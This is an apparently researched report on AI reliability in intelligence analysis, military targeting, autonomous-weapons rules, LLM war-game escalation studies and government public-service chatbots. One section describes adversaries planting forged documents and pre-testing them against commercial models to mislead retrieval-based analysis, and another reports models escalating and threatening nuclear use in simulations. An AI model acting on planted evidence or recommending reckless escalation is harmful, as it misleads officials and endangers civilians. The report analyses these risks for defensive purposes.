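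Analysts can mistake several reports that repeat one source for independent confirmation of a claim. People made this mistake before they had language models, but a model can make it more common. If a model searches an agency's files and finds three such reports, it may describe the claim as supported by several sources. Its summary then enters the files as a fourth report, which the next search may also find. To prevent this, each claim has to keep a label that identifies its original source, including any model that produced it. Software could then count the original sources instead of the reports.

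### When someone plants the evidence

Foreign governments that want to mislead analysts can publish false news items, forge documents or let an opponent overhear a staged conversation. A human analyst can ask who benefits if she believes a report. A chatbot's search software looks for passages that resemble the question, so it may rank a forgery written to match likely questions above a genuine document.

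Planting material also creates false agreement between sources. A government could put the same claim about a ship on twenty websites, worded differently on each, and a model that summarised them might report that many sources agree. Under the assumptions above, the twenty sites should count as a single source because they have one author, and a source with a motive to deceive should count for less than an honest one.

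Mixing public and secret material could also hide planted evidence. In CNN's account, the chatbot's answer about the ship combined the two, though nobody has suggested that anyone planted evidence in that case. If a model merges a false web page with genuine intercepts, the result may be classified as secret and look more trustworthy than the page itself. The restrictions on sharing it would also leave fewer people able to spot the mistake.

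An adversary may also be able to test its forgeries in advance. Hindustan Times reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff". If so, a foreign intelligence service could try forged manifests on a commercial version until it found wording that usually caused the error it wanted. An agency's ordinary tests would not reveal this risk, because a model that misreads 1% of normal manifests could still misread nearly all of those designed to fool it.

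An adversary could plant text that makes harmless goods look like weapons parts, or real weapons parts look harmless. An agency therefore needs to have people try to deceive its AI system in both ways. For its most serious judgments, the agency also needs at least one source that the adversary couldn't have written, such as a physical inspection in port.

Models can also help analysts detect deception. Software can compare thousands of web pages and find signs that one person wrote many of them, which would take a human team weeks. Analysts could use those results to judge how many independent sources they have.

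### The case for AI analysts

The CIA has serious reasons for using AI despite these risks. According to Semafor, the agency expects AI to speed up the analysis of the vast amount of information its spies and technical systems collect. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, also considers AI vital for keeping an intelligence lead over China. In April 2026, he announced the agency's first report written without human involvement and said that "AI co-workers" would be part of all its analytic platforms within two years.

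The volume of intercepted messages is a strong argument for using AI to choose which ones linguists read, even if it makes errors. In a hypothetical case, an agency intercepts 100,000 messages a day, 50 of them important, and its linguists have time to read 2,000. If they chose at random, they would find one important message a day on average. If a model chose the 2,000 and included 80% of the important ones, they would find 40. The model would miss the other ten, but choosing at random would miss nearly all of those too.

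In this example, 98% of the messages that the model selects are unimportant. That does little harm when a linguist reads each one and discards most of them, but it would be disastrous if each selection became a report that a commander might act on. The answer about the Chinese ship could also have been a useful lead. An analyst who treated it as a reason to examine the manifest would have lost perhaps an hour.

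Speed has value too, because intelligence that arrives after a decision can't inform it. But one of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". An agency can reduce this risk by spending part of the saved time checking the facts that a conclusion depends on, such as the identity of the ship's cargo. If a model cuts the work on an assessment from eight hours to one, the analyst can spend two hours on these checks and still finish five hours early.

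Analysts also make serious mistakes without AI. In 2002 American agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons. Officers in the West Midlands overstated evidence, threw away the handwritten notes of their meeting with the Dutch police, and gave too little weight to information that didn't fit their view. Warner, Reed and Coons wrote that strong tradecraft standards should keep every AI-generated error out of circulated intelligence. Agencies don't hold human analysts to a standard of zero errors, and an agency that applied it to AI would have to stop using machine translation.

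A fair comparison would give the same questions to analysts working alone, a model working alone and analysts using the model, then count the serious errors in each set of answers. The public case for AI analysts doesn't yet include such a comparison. Neither Ellis's 300 projects nor the report written without people shows how often the results were right. The projects show how much the CIA has tried, and the report shows that a model can produce one.

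According to The Decoder, Ellis has also said that humans will continue to make the important decisions. This is a limited safeguard. In CNN's account, humans decided to prepare the boarding operation because they believed a false report. Decision-makers can correct for a model's weaknesses only if they know which claims came from it and can see the evidence for them.

One of the CIA's planned uses of AI, verifying findings, may be safer than having a model write them. If a model wrongly objects to a true statement in a human analyst's draft, the analyst loses only a few minutes confirming it. Catching a false statement may stop an unjustified operation. The checker should work from the original documents and, where possible, run on a different model from any that helped write the draft. The analyst also can't assume the draft is right just because the checker raises no objections.

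## Errors in targeting and weapons

In CNN's account of the Chinese ship, officials still had time to call off the boarding. Armed forces also use AI closer to the moment of attack, when fewer people can stop an error and they have less time to do it.

### Four roles for AI in the use of force

Suppose a brigade is hunting for enemy rocket launchers. One program searches drone footage and marks objects that look like launchers. A second ranks those objects and recommends which to attack and with what weapon. The brigade may also have a drone that flies to an area, finds a launcher and attacks it without a person approving the attack. In the capital, a language model drafts options for a minister deciding how to respond to the rockets. The times in this table are rough illustrations.

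| Role | A possible error | Who can still stop it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding candidate targets | The program marks a lorry carrying pipes | Analysts, the commander and the crew that fires | Hours or days for a planned strike, minutes for a moving target |
| Recommending an action | The program proposes a bomb that would also destroy the house next door | The commander and the crew | Whatever remains after the search |
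| Selecting and engaging a target | The drone attacks the lorry | A supervising operator, if there is one and the radio link works | Seconds, or none |
| Advising on strategy | The model proposes a threat that the other side would take as preparation for war | Other advisers and the minister | Usually hours or days |

When software finds more targets, reviewers have less time for each. Four analysts working eight-hour shifts can spend nearly two minutes on each of 1,000 candidate targets, but less than one minute if there are 2,000. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) cites a case study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history, with 2,000 fewer people. Those figures don't measure how often the targets were wrong.

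AI could also catch targeting errors. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, some experts hope software will compare target lists with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. This might reveal that a building listed as a barracks is now a school. The Pentagon has announced an investigation into a strike on a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg does not attribute that strike to AI.

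Defensive weapons leave the least time for review. An anti-ship missile that travels 300 metres a second and first appears 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. If five arrive together, an operator has an average of ten seconds for each. Letting the software fire unless the operator stops it may therefore be safer than making her approve every shot, but only if she can recognise a mistake in ten seconds. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment had at most ten seconds to answer, and they sometimes changed their answers when they received advice.

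If an enemy jams the link to an attack drone, nobody can stop the drone. The only remaining safeguards are the limits the commander set before launch, such as where it may fly and for how long.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though software may first find, rank and track potential targets.

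Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment in advance by choosing the area, the period and the kind of target, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the intended time and area must stop the attack or get more input from the operator.

The directive requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. It counts a loss of function as a failure whether the cause is a coding error, a confused operator, jamming or a decoy, so a supplier can't dismiss a wrong target as the enemy's fault. The armed services must test later software changes and monitor whether new conditions call for more tests. Before approving a weapon for use, senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

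Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. Exempt weapons must still pass testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

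The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and for testing that reflects the possible consequences. A single limit would make little sense for both an interceptor over open sea and a drone over a town. Individual test plans may contain unpublished limits, but the directive doesn't require one for each weapon. It requires the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which suggests that the department had not settled them in 2023.

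The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons also depends on what counts as an operator selecting a target. The directive sets no minimum time for this decision, so a weapon could still count as semi-autonomous and avoid senior review if the operator approves each item on a computer's list after a two-second glance. The directive also excludes software that isn't part of a weapon system, which may leave out a separate program that recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

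Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Many campaigners want a rule requiring "meaningful human control", a stricter standard than "appropriate" judgment. That wording would still not specify how much time and information the person needs.

### What changed in 2026

The 2023 text was still in force in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The department doesn't appear to have published a new version, so it is unclear whether the requirements have changed.

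The memorandum defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This is close to the engineering definition, but someone still has to specify what each weapon must do and under which conditions. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days, which could provide some of those details.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how a quick revision would avoid weakening the safeguards. Gallego (2026) warned of accidental attacks on American troops and on civilians in countries that host American bases. He also warned that an adversary might cause such an accident by deceiving a hastily introduced weapon, hoping the host country would then restrict American forces. His questions covered software that recommends targets as well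 as weapons that fire by themselves.

The military had already revised its separate doctrine on targeting in April. According to NDTV, the unpublished document says that a human initiates actions in current systems, and envisages future systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. It says that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

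Moving from approval to monitoring changes what happens when the human does nothing. If an operator must approve each attack, a thirty-second distraction delays a correct attack. If her job is to monitor attacks and stop the wrong ones, the same distraction lets a mistaken attack go ahead.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprint of a New York Times article, senior officials said that the company first presented 25 pages of restrictions. After months of argument, two remained. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Hegseth that the company would not supply the military without assurances that its products would not be used for domestic surveillance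 of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without ultimate human oversight.

The restriction on weapons is partly based on concerns about reliability. NDTV reports that Anthropic insisted the technology isn't yet dependable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The first claim could become false as models improve, but the second might hold even for a model that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, if the reason for it is that a person should be held responsible for a killing.

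Hegseth's reply was mainly about authority. He said that the government decides how the military uses missiles, not Raytheon, which makes them. He has also insisted that the Pentagon may use AI in any lawful way. When Amodei refused to yield, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ended its $200 million contract. Anthropic sued, claiming illegal retaliation, according to the Associated Press.

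The legality of a use is partly separate from whether the system is reliable enough for it. A drone might have a lawful target and still hit the wrong building because its software fails in fog. The law of war limits how much risk a commander may impose on civilians, so using a very unreliable weapon could also be unlawful. But a general promise to obey the law doesn't show how often a particular model will fail.

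Neither side's reported position includes an error rate. Anthropic's restriction covers a whole class of weapons, from a drone hunting tanks in an empty desert to one searching for a person in a city. A model could plausibly be reliable enough for one and not the other. The class is also unclear. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. A ship's gun that fires by itself while an operator watches is autonomous under the directive, but it might not be "fully autonomous" under Anthropic's terms.

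Hegseth's argument is strong on who should make the final decision, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and commanders couldn't plan around several suppliers with different rules. The comparison with Raytheon is weaker on reliability. A missile has a specific purpose and a test record for that purpose, while a general-purpose model has neither until somebody tests it in a particular weapon. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how it trained the model and where it tends to fail, but less about the weapon, the enemy and the surroundings. The Pentagon could keep the final decision and still require suppliers to hand over their evidence of failures.

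Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Control over changes helps reliability, because a model altered after testing may no longer behave as it did in the tests. But as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes, the rule also stops a company from withdrawing a model because of safety concerns. A supplier that finds a dangerous fault would have to persuade the government to act.

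The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as applying to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. If suppliers read it the same way, some may hesitate to say that a model is unfit for a particular weapon.

The dispute was unresolved in August 2026. In July the Air Force had told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it told them to wait and said the outcome of the litigation could change the guidance again. A Pentagon official said the wider ban remained absolute, and by then the department had nearly finished replacing Claude on its own systems. The National Security Agency, part of the department, was still using Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally to look for weaknesses in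 computer networks. None of these steps tested Anthropic's claim about weapons.

### Admiral Bradley and the push for speed

Some commanders share part of Anthropic's concern. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in May 2026 that troops must be "very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. According to the Associated Press, he said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but people first need to be confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend. His condition closely matches the directive's aim of minimising unintended engagements. An analyst in his command had reportedly produced the Chinese ship report that spring.

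The department's AI acceleration strategy of January 2026 emphasizes speed. Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield* describes it as a plan to secure American military dominance by removing barriers to AI and investing in projects that keep the military ahead of rivals. Hegseth told Congress in April that the department was "AI-first with everything we do", according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026). He argued that American forces would gain an advantage by responding faster than an adversary.

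Hegseth's strategy is compatible with Bradley's caution if the barriers are duplicate paperwork, but not if they include the tests that would give Bradley his confidence. A memo on drone defences that Hegseth signed on 28 September contains examples of both. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. That is reasonable, because a base without defences may lose people while it waits for approval. The memo also forbids the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. A small software update could change which objects an AI-reliant weapon attacks, so the rule is safe for such weapons only if somebody tests the update before deciding that the change isn't material.

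Two days later Hegseth created Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders as saying that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems the department expands. Combat is the most realistic test, and a weapon that works only on a quiet range shouldn't pass. But errors found in combat can harm civilians, and forces may never learn who was inside a building they hit. A short record is also weak evidence about rare errors. A weapon that hits no wrong target in 100 independent attacks could still have an error rate of about 3%.

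### Language models in simulated crises

An AI strategic adviser can do harm without controlling a weapon. In an experiment described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), Rivera and colleagues studied this risk by having eight copies of a language model each run a country for 14 simulated days. Each copy chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All the models escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained on human ratings, escalated most.

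A second study, by Jensen and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 scenarios. The models differed widely, with Llama 3.1 8B escalating far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain.

Elbaum and Panter tested whether users without technical skills could reduce escalation. They reused the neutral version of the 14-day game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and played ten games under each condition. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

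In some games, the researchers lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. In others, they kept the temperature at 1 and added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. One addition was a summary of research on escalation. Another was an instruction for the model to write down how it would balance its objectives against the risk of an unwanted response, and a third was an instruction to write about ways to de-escalate.

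| Condition | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Research summary | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Reflection on balancing risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The original set-up produced an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six across the ten games. There were none with the de-escalation instruction. Countries still escalated over the 14 days, but the average score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

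Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. In their experiment, a user could more than halve the escalation in one model's choices with fewer than 50 words. This shows that a user can easily make the model less aggressive, but also that its choices are sensitive to what the user writes. An official who asked the model to reflect on showing strength might make it more aggressive, though Elbaum and Panter did not test this. Allen and Peterson found a similar sensitivity when users revealed what they hoped a data analysis would show.

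A lower score doesn't necessarily mean better advice, because a country that gave up territory without protest would also score low. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game doesn't measure whether countries achieved their other objectives, so its scores can't distinguish prudent restraint from surrender.

A more recent preprint from King's College London found that chatbots almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons in a war game, according to Desmarais. A threat is different from an attack, and nuclear powers make threats partly to avoid fighting. The finding still matters for an adviser's reliability, because a government that followed such advice in every crisis would take a serious risk each time.

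### Whether a game predicts real advice

A game of this kind could make models look more dangerous than they would be as real advisers. The model has to choose from a fixed list of actions that includes nuclear attack, whereas a human adviser could suggest waiting a day for better information. Models play every country, so one aggressive move can provoke another without a diplomat or minister intervening. A model may also treat the exercise as fiction, and crises in fiction tend to get worse. Elbaum and Panter had no human players for comparison, so the scores don't show whether officials would have escalated less.

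The games could also make models look safer than they are. A real crisis includes false reports and deception, which the games' tidy daily summaries leave out. Officials may also be tired and rushed, and so more likely to accept a confident recommendation.

The scores are therefore poor estimates of how often a model would recommend a disastrous action to a government. Comparisons within a game are more useful. If one model escalates far more than another in the same scenarios, or if its choices vary widely with the temperature setting, a defence ministry has good reason to check for the same behaviour in its own use. Those results come from particular models, many of them now old, so the ministry would have to repeat the tests on the model it plans to use.

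A closer test would copy the adviser's job. Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. A ministry could give the same invented file to the model and to experienced officers, and ask both for options. Some versions of the file should include a planted false report, and some requests should come from officials who clearly want a forceful answer. Other officers would then mark the options without knowing who wrote them, looking for any that rest on false facts or overlook how the other side might respond. Finally, the ministry could give the worst options to the officials who would normally receive them and count how many they reject.

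## Wrong answers from public-service chatbots

A parent who asks a government chatbot about childcare usually has only the answer and a link, while a minister who gets a bad military option from a model has advisers who can reject it. Britain, the United States and Canada all offer government chatbots to the public, and there is now some evidence from each country about how they fail.

### How GOV.UK Chat produces an answer

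GOV.UK Chat answers questions in the British government's phone app. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how it handles them. If a parent types "can i get help with nursery fees", a language model first classifies the question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something that official guidance can answer. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot may ask the parent to clarify it.

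The software then searches for guidance in an index of about 100,000 pages cut into roughly 700,000 sections, according to the official technical record, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*. The search compares meanings instead of exact words, so "nursery fees" can match a section on childcare costs. It then ranks more current and relevant documents higher. When officials publish or change a page, the website sends the new version to the index, which should prevent many errors caused by outdated guidance.

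One of Anthropic's Claude models writes an answer from the best-matching sections. It is instructed to use only that material, not its training data, though an instruction can't guarantee this. Another model call checks the draft for advice, tone and quality. The parent then sees the answer, links to its source pages and a reminder to check them.

The technical record lists this check by the user under "human review", although the user asked because she didn't know the rule. Wrong suggestions misled even the professional caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, so a parent will probably catch few errors unless she opens the links. The team's posts about its pilots don't report how many users open them.

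### What "90% accurate" covers

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so one that covered only part of a question failed. The team says that many of the failures were partial answers.

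This test is strict, so a 90% score on it may be better than a higher score on a test that ignores omissions. But the score counts a missing detail the same as a false statement about who qualifies. Although the team assesses accuracy and completeness separately, its post gives one overall figure with no breakdown by topic or severity. That figure isn't enough to determine whether the chatbot is cheaper than referring everyone to staff. If a referral costs £8, as in the earlier example, a chatbot that fails on 10% of answers is cheaper only if the average failure costs less than £80.

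Some partial answers are deliberate. When GOV.UK has no complete answer, the chatbot offers the most relevant guidance available. This helps if the answer makes clear that it is incomplete, but otherwise the user has no way of knowing.

The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to the questions it answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get a wrong or incomplete one, and 12 get none.

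The team reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in its app pilot. If the 90% figure comes from that review, its sampling error is less than two percentage points either way. The team's figures for users' opinions are much less certain. It reports that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, figures that match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses it analysed. With so few responses, the true share who find it useful could be from about 60% to 86%.

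The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that about 7,800 people asked the chatbot 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after its quiet release in March 2026, and that it performed as well as in the pilot. The GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users in May, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. If each user asked two in-scope questions, about 100,000 answers would be wrong or incomplete at the pilot's level of performance.

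### The childcare question

*Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the UK government's press release for the official launch in May, promised "clear, reliable answers instantly" and gave childcare entitlement as a sample question. Dan Neidle, founder of Tax Policy Associates, asked the chatbot whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare, a scheme that tops up what working parents pay for care. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, the chatbot answered that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit".

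The scheme does have an income limit, so a parent who expects an adjusted net income of more than £100,000 in the tax year can't use it. Adjusted net income is roughly all taxable income, minus items such as pension contributions.

Neidle's pay rise would take his salary to exactly £100,000. He would still be eligible if he had no other income, so the chatbot's conclusion could be right, but one pound of taxable interest would put him over the limit. The chatbot's reason is false, and a parent might rely on it later. A parent who knew about the limit could pay a little more into a pension and keep the support. A marker who checked only the conclusion might pass this answer, so markers have to check the reasons too.

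The published example doesn't show which passages the search returned, so the cause is uncertain. Perhaps none of them mentioned the limit, and the model wrote that there wasn't one. Or the model may have received the limit and misread it. An agency can look for such errors by testing values just below, at and just above every threshold in its guidance, which in this case would be incomes of £99,999, £100,000 and £100,001.

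*The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports mixed results from a test by LITRG, a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes. The chatbot correctly said that £5,000 of bank interest is below the level that requires a tax return. It wrongly said that giving a house to a sister creates no capital gains tax, although tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. When asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter fuel payment, it began its answer with "No". That is true only if the person's total income stays within £35,000, and the advice to check this came later in the answer. LITRG found that the chatbot was less than 90% accurate on tax, but the sample was small.

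A chatbot can also leave out important information unless the user knows to ask for it. When a writer for Which? asked about tax on rental income, the chatbot didn't mention new digital reporting rules for landlords with incomes above £50,000. It explained them in detail when she asked about them directly. The guidance was evidently in the index, but a landlord who has never heard of the rules won't ask about them and is still responsible for her own tax.

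### General-purpose models on government questions

Many people will ask an ordinary chatbot the same questions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, a study from the British non-profit Open Data Institute (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), tested how well the underlying models recall government guidance. The researchers collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write questions and correct answers from them. The questions came from imaginary people of different ages, incomes and levels of education, in a style based on real forum posts. This produced the 22,000 prompts that Computer Weekly reported, but the researchers tested most models on 7,355 of them and the ChatGPT models on only 500. The models had to answer without searching for information.

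Software split each answer into separate claims, and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether the expected answer supported each claim. Precision (P) is the share of claims with support. Recall (R) is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 100%. The score combines them:

score = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If the expected answer contains 10 facts and the model makes 15 claims, 9 of them supported, then P is 60%, R is 90% and the score is 72%. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

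| Model | Average score | Median score | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 87.3% | 92.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 92.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 82.9% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 89.7% | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 81.0% | 95.6% | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 78.6% | 92.7% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 74.5% | 85.7% | 1.4% |

ChatGPT 5.2's typical answer scored higher than Claude 4.5 Haiku's, but its average was lower because more of its answers scored very badly. If the smaller ChatGPT sample is representative, an agency that compared only typical answers would choose the less reliable model.

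The scores are not the share of answers that were right. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than the expected answer contained. If an expected answer had 10 facts and each supported one claim, an answer with 27 claims could score no more than 54%. Haiku averaged 87%, so the judge must often have accepted several claims for one fact, or claims that the expected answer didn't support. If it accepted several claims for one fact, an answer could reach full recall and still leave out a vital condition, such as an income limit. But Majithia and colleagues checked 100 outputs from the scoring process by hand and found only minor differences between the judge's decisions and their own.

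The main results combine all 16 topics on GOV.UK's home page, so they don't show whether models are safer on driving licences than on benefits. Computer Weekly reports that quality varied most on specialised and less common questions. One model answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could send a parent to court unnecessarily. Another gave the wrong conditions for Guardian's Allowance, a payment to people who bring up a child whose parents have died.

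The models almost never declined to answer. Even the low rates in the table may be too high, because the detection software wrongly counted about 0.7% of ordinary answers as refusals. Only Kimi K2 declined clearly more often than that. GOV.UK Chat left 12% of questions unanswered, which is frustrating for users, but a model that always responds would probably have answered some of those questions wrongly.

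Shorter answers didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers added three sample answers to the instructions, six models wrote less, and five of those six scored lower. An agency that asks its supplier for briefer answers therefore needs to retest accuracy.

The study provides little evidence about GOV.UK Chat, which does have a search step. The Government Digital Service claims that its chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but gives no figures for those assistants.

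### The American tax agency's scripted chatbot

Chatbots that don't use a language model tend to fail more visibly. Since 2021 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has offered a scripted one to people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. It matches menu choices and typed keywords to prewritten responses. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, tested it in March 2025.

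TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reports weaknesses in 29 of 206 menu paths (14%). Some contained broken links, and one response offered a form without explaining how to complete it. The chatbot failed to recognise, or responded inadequately to, 44 of 53 terms entered in its search box (83%), sometimes returning lines of computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

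These figures don't measure how often the tax advice was wrong, because they include faults such as broken links, which aren't false statements. Users can also see most of these faults. Someone who types "debit card" and gets the opening menu again knows to look elsewhere, but Neidle had no such sign that the answer about the childcare limit was wrong.

More seriously, TIGTA found that the IRS couldn't tell how well its chat services worked. The IRS had no performance measures for them, yet it made live chat with staff permanent in June 2025. Its records showed one employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allows only three. They also showed 635,684 outcomes for 613,056 live chats. Staff used the same code for chats that answered the taxpayer's question and chats that sent the taxpayer to another part of the IRS, so even a correct count of outcomes wouldn't measure accuracy.

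The IRS chatbot ended some sessions with a two-question survey and thanked users for feedback that would "help improve our service". Officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. Managers had nevertheless credited chatbots with reducing demand for the phone line. The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and says it has corrected the broken links and inadequate responses. According to MeriTalk, other IRS surveys showed that 80% of taxpayers found its chatbots unhelpful.

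### Canada's two tax chatbots

The Canada Revenue Agency's older chatbot, Charlie, also works from scripts. According to Castanet's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI*, the federal auditor general, Karen Hogan, found that Charlie gave correct information about a third of the time. The agency's staff did worse on personal income tax, giving accurate answers to fewer than one in five callers. The agency also answered very few of its calls.

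The agency has since introduced a version that uses generative AI, with a target of 90% accuracy. Western Standard, drawing on internal documents obtained by Blacklock's Reporter, presents that target as the chatbot's actual record, with one answer in ten wrong. But the documents it describes set 90% as a benchmark, and the article cites no test of whether the chatbot met it. The article calls both versions Charlie, so it isn't always clear which one a figure describes.

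Managers justified the target by writing that no generative AI system can be 100% accurate. That is a reason to accept some errors, but it doesn't explain why they chose 90% instead of 80% or 98%. The right target would depend on how much harm the remaining errors do. Examples in the documents include answers that sent people to obsolete tax forms and answers that wrongly told them they could change their direct deposit details by phone. Filing on an obsolete form might do much more harm than losing half an hour to a needless call.

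Only 36.4% of users who left feedback were satisfied. People with complaints may be more likely to leave feedback, so satisfaction among all users could be higher. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy, because users can be pleased with a wrong answer or annoyed by a correct one that gives them bad news.

### Whether beating the staff is enough

Ian Murray, Britain's minister for digital government, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat is "much more accurate than the human context". He may be right, but the GOV.UK Chat team's published pilot results don't include a test of helpline staff. His comparison reflects the minimum standard mentioned earlier, that an AI system should be at least as reliable as the people it replaces.

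Canada's case shows how low this standard can be. Charlie was wrong about two-thirds of the time and would apparently still have passed. Replacing the staff with Charlie might have reduced the number of wrong answers, but most people would still have received one. The agency could also have trained its staff or rewritten its guidance. Anatoliy Gruzd, who holds a Canadian research chair in digital technologies, told Castanet that the agency should find out why its staff make mistakes before starting any major AI project. If the cause is unclear guidance, a chatbot that draws on the same guidance may make the same mistakes.

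The evidence doesn't even establish that Charlie was more accurate than the staff. The figure for staff covers personal income tax, and Castanet doesn't report whether Charlie was tested on the same questions. Western Standard cites earlier audits in which staff were wrong up to 46% of the time, whereas they gave Hogan's callers wrong answers to more than 80% of personal tax questions. Staff accuracy seems to depend heavily on what callers ask.

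American staff also make mistakes. CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* reports that inspectors asked employees one of three questions on each visit where they could. On 20 of the 91 visits, employees wrongly answered a question about recovering a share of a joint refund that had gone towards a spouse's old tax debt. The error rate on that question was at least 22%, and probably much higher, because the inspectors asked other questions on some visits. But one difficult question can't show how accurate the staff are in general.

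A fair comparison between a chatbot and a phone line must use the same questions for both, because people often take simple questions to a chatbot and difficult ones to a person. In this invented example, each handles 1,000 questions.

| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 846 of 900 (94%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 91% |
| Phone staff | 192 of 200 (96%) | 600 of 800 (75%) | 79% |

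The staff are better at both kinds of question, but the chatbot has the higher overall score. If the agency closed the phone line because of that score, accuracy on the hard questions would fall from 75% to 60%.

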